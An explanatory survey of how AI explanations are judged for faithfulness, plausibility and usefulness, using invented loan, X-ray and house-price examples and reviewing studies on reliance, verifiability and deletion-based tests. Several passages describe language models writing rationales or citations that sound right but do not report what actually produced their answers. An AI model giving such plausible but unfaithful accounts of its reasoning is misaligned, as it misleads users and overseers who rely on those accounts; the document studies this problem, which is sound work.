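# Accurate but unhelpful: faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness in the explanations AI models give

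## Three questions to ask of a model's explanation

In artificial intelligence, an explanation is an account of why a model produced a particular output, such as why a bank's system scored a loan application too low or why a chatbot recommended one drug over another. The field that builds and tests these accounts is called explainable AI. Developers use explanations to look for faults in a model, and regulators use them to look for discrimination. People affected by a decision mostly want to know what they can do about it.

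Anyone judging a model's explanation can ask whether it accurately reports what produced the answer, whether it convinces readers, and whether it helps them make better decisions. Researchers call these properties faithfulness, plausibility and utility. An explanation can have one without the others, and much confusion in the field comes from treating evidence of one as evidence of another.

### The explanations a user meets

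The simplest kind of explanation highlights part of the input. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a film review, "The movie was boring but visually ok", in which a model might pick out "boring" as the word that led to its negative verdict. A feature attribution scores every part of the input for its influence on the answer. These scores often come from a surrogate, a simple model that researchers fit to imitate the original. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. For example, replacing "boring" with "great" would have made the verdict positive.

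Language models can also write out reasons in prose. A rationale is a text, or a marked part of the input, offered as the reason for an answer. If the model that gave the answer also wrote the rationale, it is a self-explanation. If the model wrote it after the answer was fixed, it is also a post-hoc explanation and cannot have shaped the answer.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. It can shape the answer, because the model generates each new word from the words already there, but it is hard to tell by reading whether a given step did so. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's effect by having a model finish the problem many times from that step and counting how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the trace had two similar-looking steps, both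 saying that there might be a mistake somewhere. One left the model's chance of reaching its original answer unchanged, while the other, which uncovered a sign error in the position of a point, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

Users of the leading commercial models usually do not see the trace. OpenAI does not release its models' raw reasoning but offers an optional summary. Google's developer documentation page *Gemini thinking* states that developers receive only the final answer by default but can switch on summaries of the model's thoughts. Anthropic's equivalent page for the Claude models, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought, that a different model writes the summary, and that the newer models omit the summary unless a developer requests it.

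This is a change from an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose thought process Anthropic made visible to users. When Google replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries, developers protested. According to VentureBeat, Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product manager, replied that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app anyway.

A summary of the trace adds a second possible source of error, because the trace itself may be wrong about what produced the answer. Readers outside the company cannot check the summary against the trace, and its style does not help them tell the two apart. The sample summary in OpenAI's documentation, for a question about the capital of France, is written in the first person and reads like the model's own thinking.

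### A refused loan, explained four ways

Here is an invented case. A self-employed electrician applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank refuses because its model's score falls below the threshold. Suppose the bank's engineers know exactly what lowered the score, which in practice almost nobody does. Two facts decided it: the electrician has drawn 91% of her credit card limit, and her oldest credit account is only 26 months old. With less than half the limit drawn and everything else the same, she would have passed. Her income is uneven from month to month, but this made next to no difference. The bank could send her any of the following:

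- A score sheet with 400 rows, one for each input, and entries such as "rev_util_90d: −1.84". Every number is right, and she cannot make sense of any of them.
- A one-line notice: "Your credit history outweighed your income in this decision." It is true and anyone can read it, but it gives her nothing to do next.
- A letter about her income: "As a self-employed applicant, you could not show steady earnings." This is just what people expect a bank to worry about. It is also false as an account of the refusal. She might spend a year evening out her earnings, apply again with the same card balance, and fail again.
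- A letter about her card: "You are using 91% of your card limit, and your oldest account is 26 months old. With a balance below half the limit and no other change, you would have passed."

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the model's answer. The score sheet, the notice and the card letter are faithful, and the income letter is not. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard. A faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they worked together. By that standard the notice is less faithful than the card letter, because "credit history" combines two separate factors. It therefore makes sense to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) recommends this because any explanation simplifies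 the process it describes and so loses something.

Except in invented examples, nobody can look up the true cause of a model's answer and compare it with the explanation. Researchers rely on indirect tests instead, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, so it depends on who is reading. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lay person may find a medical explanation persuasive because of its technical terms, while a doctor spots the faulty reasoning in it. Similarly, the income letter would probably convince the electrician, but it would not convince the engineer who built the scoring model.

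Readability is a separate matter. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that people whose job was to find errors in reasoning traces complained that the traces were too long and repetitive, and hard to follow where the model doubled back to correct itself. Even a perfectly faithful trace could be as unhelpful to a reader as the score sheet is to the electrician.

Utility is the measured improvement in a reader's performance on a stated task when the explanation is added:

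utility = performance with the answer and the explanation − performance with the answer alone

The second term matters because comparing people who have an AI's answer and explanation with people who have no AI would count the answer's benefit as part of the explanation's. Utility also depends on the stated task. The one-line notice has no utility for an applicant planning her next step, but it could have some for an auditor who needs to know whether the bank's model gives more weight to income or to credit history.

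Perceived helpfulness is how useful readers say an explanation was. The electrician might well rate the income letter highly on the day it arrives, because it is clear, polite and apparently specific. A survey would record that rating but not the wasted year.

### Two senses of "correct"

People who call an explanation correct may mean that it is faithful, meaning true of the model. They may also mean that it is factually correct, meaning its statements are true of the world, whatever caused the model's decision. In the income letter, the statement that the electrician's earnings are uneven is factually correct but not faithful, because the uneven earnings had almost nothing to do with the refusal.

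The reverse can also happen. Suppose the bank has confused two customers with the same name, and the electrician owes nothing on her card. The card letter is then wrong about her finances but still describes the model's decision accurately, because the 91% figure did lower her score. It is also more useful than before, because she can dispute the record. If an editor removed the figure because it was false, she would lose the information she needs to do that.

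Agarwal and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical case similar to the income letter. A model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin level, which look like sensible medical grounds to the physician. But the prediction is actually based on the number of days since the patient's last visit. The physician can check everything the explanation says about the patient against the chart and find nothing wrong, because the error is in the claim that the prediction was based on those facts.

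Citations raise the same problem. Many systems give a language model documents to answer from and have it cite them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes two cases. In the first, the model takes its answer from the document it cites. In the second, it already had the answer from training and then found a document that agrees. The outputs are identical and the citation is accurate in both cases, but the citation shows where the answer came from only in the first.

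A faithful explanation can also report bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues do not strictly require a faithful trace to be logically sound, since the model itself may reason badly. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) likewise treats a trace's validity and its faithfulness as separate questions. *RFEval* (2026) inserted passages that argued for a wrong answer into models' reasoning. A model whose answer follows from its stated reasoning will then tend to answer wrongly, and the paper calls such answers "faithfully wrong". After accounting for differences between models and between tasks, the paper found no reliable relation between accuracy and faithfulness (a correlation of 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero). A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model's stated reasons are its real ones.

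### Accepting and rejecting the AI's answer

In many experiments on utility, a person sees an AI's answer, with or without an explanation, and accepts or rejects it. The answer may be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The two kinds of error have standard names, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) defines as follows.

| | The AI's answer is right | The AI's answer is wrong |
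|---|---|---|
| The user accepts it | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| The user rejects it | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

Reliance is how often people follow the AI's answer, right or wrong. Discrimination is how much more often they accept its right answers than its wrong ones:

discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

An explanation can change one without changing the other. The invented figures below describe 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the AI gets 70 right. Because each question has only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one.

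| What the user sees | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reliance | Discrimination | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 56 of 70 (80%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 74% | 20 points | 68 |
| Answer with a persuasive explanation | 63 of 70 (90%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 84% | 20 points | 72 |
| Answer with an informative explanation | 63 of 70 (90%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 72% | 60 points | 84 |

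The persuasive explanation makes people more likely to accept all the AI's answers, right or wrong. They make four more correct decisions, although they are no better at telling good answers from bad. The gain comes entirely from the AI being right more often than wrong. If it had been right on only 30 of the 100 questions, the same rise in acceptance would have led to four fewer correct decisions. So a rise in accuracy does not by itself show that an explanation helped anyone judge the AI's answers.

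Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to inferring over- and underreliance directly from the four outcomes. The first row of invented figures shows why. Users make 68 correct decisions where the AI alone would have made 70, which suggests that they should have followed it more. But their most common error is accepting a wrong answer (18 cases, against 14 right answers rejected), which suggests that they should have followed it less. Accepting a wrong answer can also be sensible, if the AI is nearly always right and nothing about the case looks odd.

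Their own definition counts only the cases in which the person and the AI start from different answers, since agreement reveals nothing about who followed whom:

reliance level = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

They then use decision theory to compare real users with an ideally rational one. This lets them measure separately how much people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases. A practical drawback is that the experimenter has to collect each person's own answer before showing them the AI's.

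### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary is older than today's language models. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 work and list near-synonyms that other authors have used, including fidelity, descriptive accuracy and transparency.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers judged explanations by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use. The most demanding kind tests the explanation with people who do the actual work, such as doctors making diagnoses. A less demanding kind tests it with lay people on a simplified task. The least demanding kind involves no people and scores the explanation on a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features it uses.

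For the simplified tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that people try to predict a model's output from the input and the explanation, or work out what would have to change to get a different output. These tasks test simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's behaviour, with or without an explanation. The card letter does well here because, after reading it, the electrician can predict what will happen if she pays down her balance.

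Later that year, Herman (2017) warned in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that testing explanations on people could make the explanations worse. Herman distinguished descriptive explanations, which stay as close to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. Users tend to trust and understand a model better when it matches their expectations, so if those expectations are mistaken, an explanation that fits them can score higher than an accurate one. Researchers then copy whatever scored well, without necessarily knowing why. Herman proposed first producing the most accurate explanation and testing it without people, then simplifying it for users. For instance, a decision tree 40 levels deep might be cut to ten.

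Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers should state whether an evaluation measures plausibility or faithfulness, and never use one to measure the other. They imagined a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. They also argued that tests of faithfulness should not use human opinion, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The same paper set out three assumptions behind existing tests.

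Agarwal and colleagues applied the distinction to the self-explanations of language models, where they thought the problem was worse. These models learn from human writing, and then from human raters who reward answers that seem coherent. Both stages favour explanations that sound right, whether or not they match the computation that produced the answer. Agarwal and colleagues define plausibility as coherence with human reasoning and understanding. This differs slightly from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, since a reader can follow an argument without being convinced by it.

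Herrewijnen and colleagues have since proposed adding "actionability", an explanation's capacity to help people make informed decisions and act on them. This is close to utility, but utility as defined above is a measured result on a particular task. They accept that an explanation can be faithful to the model and still be too technical, or too far from what the user is trying to do, to support a decision. The electrician's score sheet is too technical to help her, and the one-line notice has no bearing on her next step.

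## Arguments about whether an accurate explanation must be useful

An explanation can be accurate without being useful. Every number in the electrician's 400-row score sheet was right, but she could do nothing with it. Researchers account for this in different ways, and they disagree about how much accuracy matters to someone who has a decision to make.

### Accurate answers to the wrong question

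*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of its main findings is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some alternative, which Miller calls the foil. The review also found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and that they pick one or two causes from a list that may be endless.

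Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. A user asks why it labelled one picture a spider instead of a beetle, and the program replies that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six, which is enough to answer the question. The user then asks why another picture is a bee and not a fly. "It has six legs" may be an accurate report of something the program used, but flies also have six legs, so the user needs to be told about the bee's sting and extra pair of wings.

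Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) point out in *Explainable AI* that questions of this form are often easier to answer than a request for the full cause, because the explainer can give a complete answer knowing only how the two cases differ.

This fits poorly with the standard that Barez and colleagues set, under which a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors. The electrician wants to know why the bank refused her instead of approving her, and a longer list of true causes can make the answer hard to find. However, Miller notes that cognitive biases influence which causes people select, so a system that imitated human habits might well choose the electrician's uneven income because that is what everyone expects. The review also deals mainly with how people explain things to each other. It does not measure whether contrastive explanations lead to better decisions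 with an AI, which would require defining a better decision.

### Explanations as information for a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, take their definition from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. In their view, an explanation is valuable to the extent that it improves decisions on a specified task. One of their examples is a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. A decision task like this has four parts:

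- **Actions:** the physician can order the biopsy or not.
- **States:** the patient either has the disease or does not, and the physician does not know which.
- **Payoffs:** a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Going without a biopsy scores a fixed amount in between, say 0.5.
- **A prior:** this is the probability of each state before the physician learns anything about the particular patient.

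Anything the physician then observes is a signal, whether it is an X-ray, an AI's risk score or an explanation of that score. The value of a signal is the most that anyone could gain by using it:

value of a signal = best expected payoff with the signal − best expected payoff with the prior alone

Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of patients have the disease. A physician who knows only this would average 0.4 by ordering a biopsy for everyone and 0.5 by ordering none, so the best choice is to order none. A scan divides the patients into two equal groups, with disease rates of 70% and 10%. The physician can now average 0.7 in the high-risk group by ordering biopsies and 0.5 in the low-risk group by ordering none. The overall average rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so the scan is worth 0.1.

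Information has value in this sense only if it could change a decision. A scan that divided the patients into groups with rates of 45% and 35% would tell the physician something about the disease, but it would have no value because going without a biopsy would still be the better choice in both groups.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

These calculations assume an ideal reasoner who knows how often each combination of signals occurs with each state, updates the probabilities accordingly, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Nobody with the same information can do better on average, so the ideal reasoner's score is an upper limit for real people. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information in a similar way. It adds that people helped by an AI may fall short of the limit because they misread its recommendations or give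 them too much or too little weight.

Guo and colleagues then prove a result that looks at first like bad news for the whole field. Let X be the input, Ŷ the model's prediction, and Z an explanation that some method computes from X and Ŷ. Let R( ) stand for the ideal reasoner's expected payoff, given whatever is in the brackets. Their Proposition 1 is:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

In other words, an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the prediction.

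To see why, compare two ideal reasoners, Ann and Ben. Both have the input and the prediction, but only Ann has the explanation. Ann can ignore the explanation, so she cannot do worse than Ben. Ben can compute the explanation from the input and the prediction, so he cannot do worse than Ann. Their scores are therefore equal. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that if one signal can be produced from another without using the true state, it cannot be more valuable than the original for any decision.

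The proof does not depend on whether the explanation is faithful, so the result holds for a misleading account of the model's workings as well as a perfect one. It would also hold for an explanation that includes some randomness, such as a language model's prose, as long as the randomness was independent of the true state.

It also follows that the model's prediction is useless to an ideal reasoner who sees everything the model sees, because the model computed it from the same input. Real people fall far short of this ideal. An ideal physician would extract all the information in an X-ray and would not need an AI.

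Under the proposition, explanations can therefore still help real people, because people cannot extract everything the input contains. The total at the bottom of a long bill is useful for the same reason. It adds no information to the figures above it, but few people can add up forty numbers at a glance.

It also matters whether the reader has the input. The electrician cannot see the bank's record of her, so even an ideal reasoner in her place would learn from the card letter that the bank has her at 91% of her limit. An ideal reasoner would also learn something from an explanation that quotes a document they had never seen.

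Guo and colleagues describe several kinds of limited reader:

- A misinformed reader takes in only a blurred version of the input, like a doctor who overlooks a faint shadow on an X-ray. An explanation can help by pointing to the shadow.
- A misoptimising reader has the right beliefs but chooses badly, perhaps for lack of time. This reader can use an explanation as a rough check on the AI. If it highlights the features that the reader would have relied on, the AI's answer probably deserves more weight.
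- An uninformed reader has no idea how the features or the AI's answers relate to the truth, and so cannot judge any explanation. This reader gains only if the explanation directly states something about the truth, such as how likely the AI is to be right.

### An invented example: from 70 good decisions to 80

Suppose an AI examines chest X-rays from 100 patients, says whether each has pneumonia, and is right in 70 cases. Someone who cannot read X-rays must accept or reject each answer, and a good decision is either accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. If they have no way to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong, their best policy is to accept them all, which gives 70 good decisions.

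An explanation that highlights the lungs in every image may be perfectly faithful, because the AI may have based all its answers on the lungs. But it looks the same in the 70 right cases as in the 30 wrong ones, so the reader has no reason to treat any case differently, and the number of correct answers stays at 70.

A different explanation shows that in 20 cases the AI relied on a metal marker that a technician had left in the frame. The AI is wrong in 15 of those 20. A reader who rejects all 20 makes 15 good decisions and 5 bad ones. In the other 80 cases the AI is right 65 times, so accepting those answers gives 65 more good decisions:

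65 + 15 = 80

The reader still cannot check any individual answer. She does better because the explanation separates a group of cases with a high error rate from the rest. But she has to know that the marker is a bad sign. If she took it as a sign of thoroughness and accepted all 20 answers, she would be back at 70.

The difference between the groups must also be large enough to change her decision. If the AI were wrong in only 8 of the 20 marker cases, its error rate would be 40% there and about 28% elsewhere. Accepting would still be right more often than not, and she would again make 70 correct decisions in total. But if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one, even a 40% error rate might be reason enough to reject.

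### Potential and actual value

An explanation may help people less than expected in an experiment because it contained little useful information or because they used it poorly. Guo and colleagues define three quantities to distinguish these cases.

| Quantity | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(X) − R(prior alone) | The most that anyone could gain by using all the information in the input |
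| Human-complementary value | R(X) − R(human decisions) | The part of that information that people's decisions without the explanation do not already reflect |
| Behavioural value | People's average payoff with the explanation − their average payoff without it | What people actually gain |

The theoretic value depends on the task, not the explanation. Guo and colleagues regard this as an advantage because researchers should first check that the task leaves room for improvement. They then calculate how much of the value the explanation provides by itself. The rest is available only if the explanation leads people to use the input better.

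To calculate R(human decisions), a researcher imagines giving the ideal reasoner only the decisions that people made without the explanation. The reasoner can correct for consistent mistakes. If people always reject good loan applicants and accept bad ones, for example, the reasoner can reverse their decisions and get every one right. Whatever the reasoner still cannot work out is information that people did not use.

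The behavioural value is what the previous section called utility. Researchers estimate it by randomly assigning people to see the explanation or not. It is negative if the explanation makes decisions worse. It can exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who knows only the prior. Guo and colleagues take that as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling people the prior could have improved their decisions.

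In the X-ray example, suppose the reader is unsure about the marker and rejects only 10 of the 20 marked cases, picked at random. On average she makes 75 good decisions, 5 more than she would without the explanation. Rejecting all 20 would have gained her 10, so the explanation isn't responsible for the whole shortfall.

Guo and colleagues also tried the calculation on real hospital records. The task was to decide from chest X-rays whether to do a biopsy, with blood tests for heart trouble standing in for the true diagnosis. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what a physician could score from the prior alone. Explanations that showed similar past patients carried more information by themselves than feature attributions, but all of them fell well short of the total. For the human-complementary value, the researchers inferred physicians' decisions by applying a rule to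 radiologists' reports, because they had no direct record of those decisions.

### A reanalysis of two experiments

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other crowdworkers had written the fakes. The AI, a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, was right about 87% of the time. Each participant judged 20 reviews with one kind of help, and 80 people took part in each condition.

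One kind of help was a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights. Because the model only adds up weights, these words did count most. Another kind showed two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one fake.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review alone | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer and the heatmap | 72.5% |
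| The AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Adding the heatmap raised people's accuracy by more than ten points over showing the answer alone. But Lai and Tan also gave some participants a heatmap that shaded random words, and it too made them follow the AI more often. Participants followed the AI on 73.4% of reviews with the random heatmap and 78.7% with the real one.

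Lai and Tan take the difference between those two figures as evidence that the real heatmap helped people beyond a placebo effect. But participants seem to have gained mostly by simply following the AI more often, and very little by telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They got 72.5% of the reviews right. Someone who followed the AI on a random 78.7% of the reviews, and went against it on the rest, would get about 71% right, because the AI is usually right.

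In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues estimated the behavioural value of the real heatmap at 0.10, or ten percentage points of accuracy. The value was 0.08 for the similar reviews and 0.07 for the random heatmap, with overlapping margins of error. They attribute the gains to the room for improvement, because people's own decisions reflected only about a fifth of the theoretic value. That explains why some kind of help could work, but not why random shading worked nearly as well as the model's actual weights.

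In the other experiment, Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. People can usually tell a positive review from a negative one, and almost all of the explanations, by themselves, added no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure in advance, but they already knew the result, so this is weaker evidence than an actual advance prediction.

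### A prediction made in advance

An overlapping team did make such a prediction in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 421 people to estimate house prices in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Participants saw six facts about each house. The researchers had relabelled two of them, the year of remodelling and a quality rating, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales, so participants could see the values but not interpret them.

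One AI model used all six facts. Another, about equally accurate, used only the four that people could read. The researchers expected the six-fact model to help more because it could supply what people were missing. They also expected people to do best if the explanation showed where the model had this extra information.

Some participants saw SHAP values, a common type of feature attribution, which here showed how many dollars each fact added to or subtracted from the AI's estimate. With the six-fact model, these participants reduced their error by 5.9 percentage points, while people who saw no explanation reduced it by 6.0. A third group, which saw the same SHAP values with highlights on the facts that gave the model information people tended to lack, reduced its error by 6.9 points. The researchers had identified these facts from an earlier group's unaided guesses.

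The SHAP values described the model equally well with and without the highlights, but on their own they helped people no more than having no explanation. People benefited from knowing where the model had something to add. The extra gain was only about one percentage point, in a task that the researchers had designed to leave people short of information. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

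### An audit with a simulated reader

The same approach works for decisions about a model itself. Guo and colleagues trained two small language models, one on toxic internet comments and the other on harmless ones. The task was to tell from a sample of a model's output which comments it was trained on.

The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, described each feature in words. Readers saw one to five of the most important features.

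Three features brought an ideal reasoner close to the limit, and adding more made almost no difference. The readers' accuracy rose much less. It did not improve with one or two features, and rose by 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. The explanations contained nearly all the information needed, but the readers used little of it.

Qwen3-14B also acted as the reader in this test, so the figures measure how well one language model used the descriptions. A trained human auditor might do better or worse.

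### Whether the reader must be able to check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a simpler criterion: an explanation helps people decide to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. In the paper's example, an AI says that a maze has a way through and draws the route. Finding a route can take a long search, but anyone can check a drawn one in seconds. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

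Most explanations do not let a reader check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld describe a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlights look reasonable and may faithfully show what the AI relied on, but they do not reveal that the answer is wrong. By contrast, if someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm lets them confirm the answer. Both explanations highlight text, so the format does not determine whether a reader can check the answer.

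An explanation that allows checking can help even when the AI is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies images with 10% accuracy and a person who manages 80% alone. If the person can recognise the AI's right answers whenever they appear, and otherwise works alone, their accuracy rises to 82%:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of these. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 showed complementary performance, and in those three, so did people who saw only the AI's answers and its confidence in them.

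The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. Complementary performance is also a much harder test than utility. Their list counts the deception study as a failure because people with the heatmap did worse (72.5%) than the AI (87%), but the heatmap was a success by the definition of utility used here.

Guo and colleagues reply that verifiability matters only to the extent that an explanation directly reveals the truth about the case. An explanation can also help because it correlates with the AI's mistakes, as the metal marker did in the X-ray example. Even a general warning that a model is unreliable could help, if it led people to rely more on their own knowledge.

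Fok and Weld agree that a doctor should worry if a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung. But they think such cases are rare, because an AI that makes a mistake often has a believable reason for it. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the doctor may reject a correct diagnosis. And unless there are only two possible answers, someone who rejects the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

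The remaining dispute is about how often explanations give readers useful clues without letting them verify the answer. The deception study is poor evidence on this, because random shading produced most of the gain. The house-price experiment is better evidence, because highlighting a few facts reduced people's errors even though nobody can verify a price from those facts. But the effect was small and the task was artificial.

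### Whether a useful explanation must be faithful

None of these researchers thinks faithfulness is enough to make an explanation useful, but they disagree about whether it is necessary. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Guo and colleagues, citing the philosopher Andrés Páez, say that properties such as faithfulness are neither necessary nor sufficient for improving human understanding. Fok and Weld call faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, although they think it may help people learn over time what an AI can do.

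The case against requiring faithfulness is strongest where the reader can check the answer. Fok and Weld refer to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of people who reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards. The justification does not describe how they got the answer, but it may still show that the answer is right. Similarly, suppose an AI guesses from the look of a maze that there is a way through, and a separate program then draws the route. The drawing is an unfaithful account of how the AI made its guess, but it proves that the guess is correct.

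The electrician's decision is different, because what she should change depends on how the bank's model works, and the income letter was wrong about that. The audit for toxic training is similar, because an explanation unconnected to the model's inner workings could reveal anything about its training only by luck.

Faithfulness can also matter when the question is about the world. In the X-ray example, suppose the explanation still cites the metal marker in 20 cases, but those 20 have nothing to do with what the AI actually used. The AI would then be wrong in about 6 of them, the same rate as in the other 80. A reader who rejected all 20 would make 6 good decisions there and 56 in the other 80, for a total of 62. She would have made 70 good decisions by accepting everything.

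This supports Herrewijnen and colleagues on explanations that readers use to judge when the AI is likely to be wrong. If such an explanation is unfaithful, a reader who acts on it may do worse than with no explanation, and can't tell from the explanation that it is unfaithful. The support doesn't extend to explanations that let readers check the answer. For example, readers can check a route drawn through a maze, so it is safe to act on however the AI reached its conclusion.

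### Treating a rationale as an argument

Herrewijnen and colleagues also recommend, seemingly at odds with their own position, that people treat a language model's self-explanations as arguments to evaluate critically, instead of as accounts of how the model reached its answer. For example, a model could set out the clinical evidence for and against several possible diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Different models could also argue for different views.

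The two positions are compatible if the doctor uses the rationale only as information about the patient. If the rationale mentions a raised white blood cell count, the doctor can look at the chart and decide how much the count matters, whether or not the count influenced the model. The rationale then needs to be factually correct and relevant, and it can help by pointing to evidence the doctor had missed.

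However, an argument for the AI's answer helps a reader judge that answer only if right answers tend to come with better arguments than wrong ones. If a model can argue equally well for either, its arguments don't help the reader tell them apart, just like the explanation that highlighted the lungs in every X-ray. Showing the doctor the case for each diagnosis guards against one-sided arguments, but the doctor still has to be able to tell a strong case from one that is only well written. Herrewijnen and colleagues proposed this approach but did not test it.

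*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that a language model should not get credit for explaining a human decision just because its argument is useful. Asked why someone turned down a gamble, for example, a model may predict the choice correctly and write a convincing rationale that mentions loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Neither the prediction nor the rationale shows that loss aversion caused the choice, because a system could do equally well by predicting the choice in some other way and then making up a plausible story.

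Wang would accept that such a model predicts and produces rationales, but would not accept that it explains until a test could distinguish it from the storyteller. In the gamble example, researchers could change which outcomes people see as losses and check whether people's choices shift as the rationale implies.

Wang focuses on people's decisions and treats a model's faithfulness to its own computation as a separate question, but Wang's reasoning also applies to self-explanations. A model's rationale is useful if it helps a doctor reach the right diagnosis, but researchers still have to test the model to find out whether the rationale reports what produced its answer.

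## Tests run on models without human readers

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful without showing it to anyone. They change the input, the model's written reasoning or the model itself, then run the model again and compare its behaviour with what the explanation implied. The result does not depend on how convincing the explanation sounds or whether anyone could understand or use it.

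### Deleting the words behind an answer

If a model based its answer on certain words, it should become less confident when those words disappear. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built two scores on this idea:

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(rationale alone)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. A faithful rationale should score high on comprehensiveness, because the model needed those words. It should score low on sufficiency, because the model can reach nearly the same answer from those words alone. (The name is confusing, since a low score means that the rationale is sufficient.)

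Suppose a model gives the verdict "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the film review "The movie was boring but visually ok". This figure and those below are invented.

| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "boring" | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| "movie" | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

"Boring" is the more faithful rationale by both scores. Comprehensiveness can also be negative. If removing the words "visually ok" made the model more confident in its answer, those words had been counting against that answer.

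A feature attribution gives every word a score, so the researcher has to decide how many of the highest-scoring words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and averaged the results. They also repeated the test with random scores, because deleting half of a review will affect most models whichever words are removed.

ERASER contains seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for the right answer, so it also shows how far each method agrees with human readers. These are the results for film reviews:

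| Method | Agreement with people's markings | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

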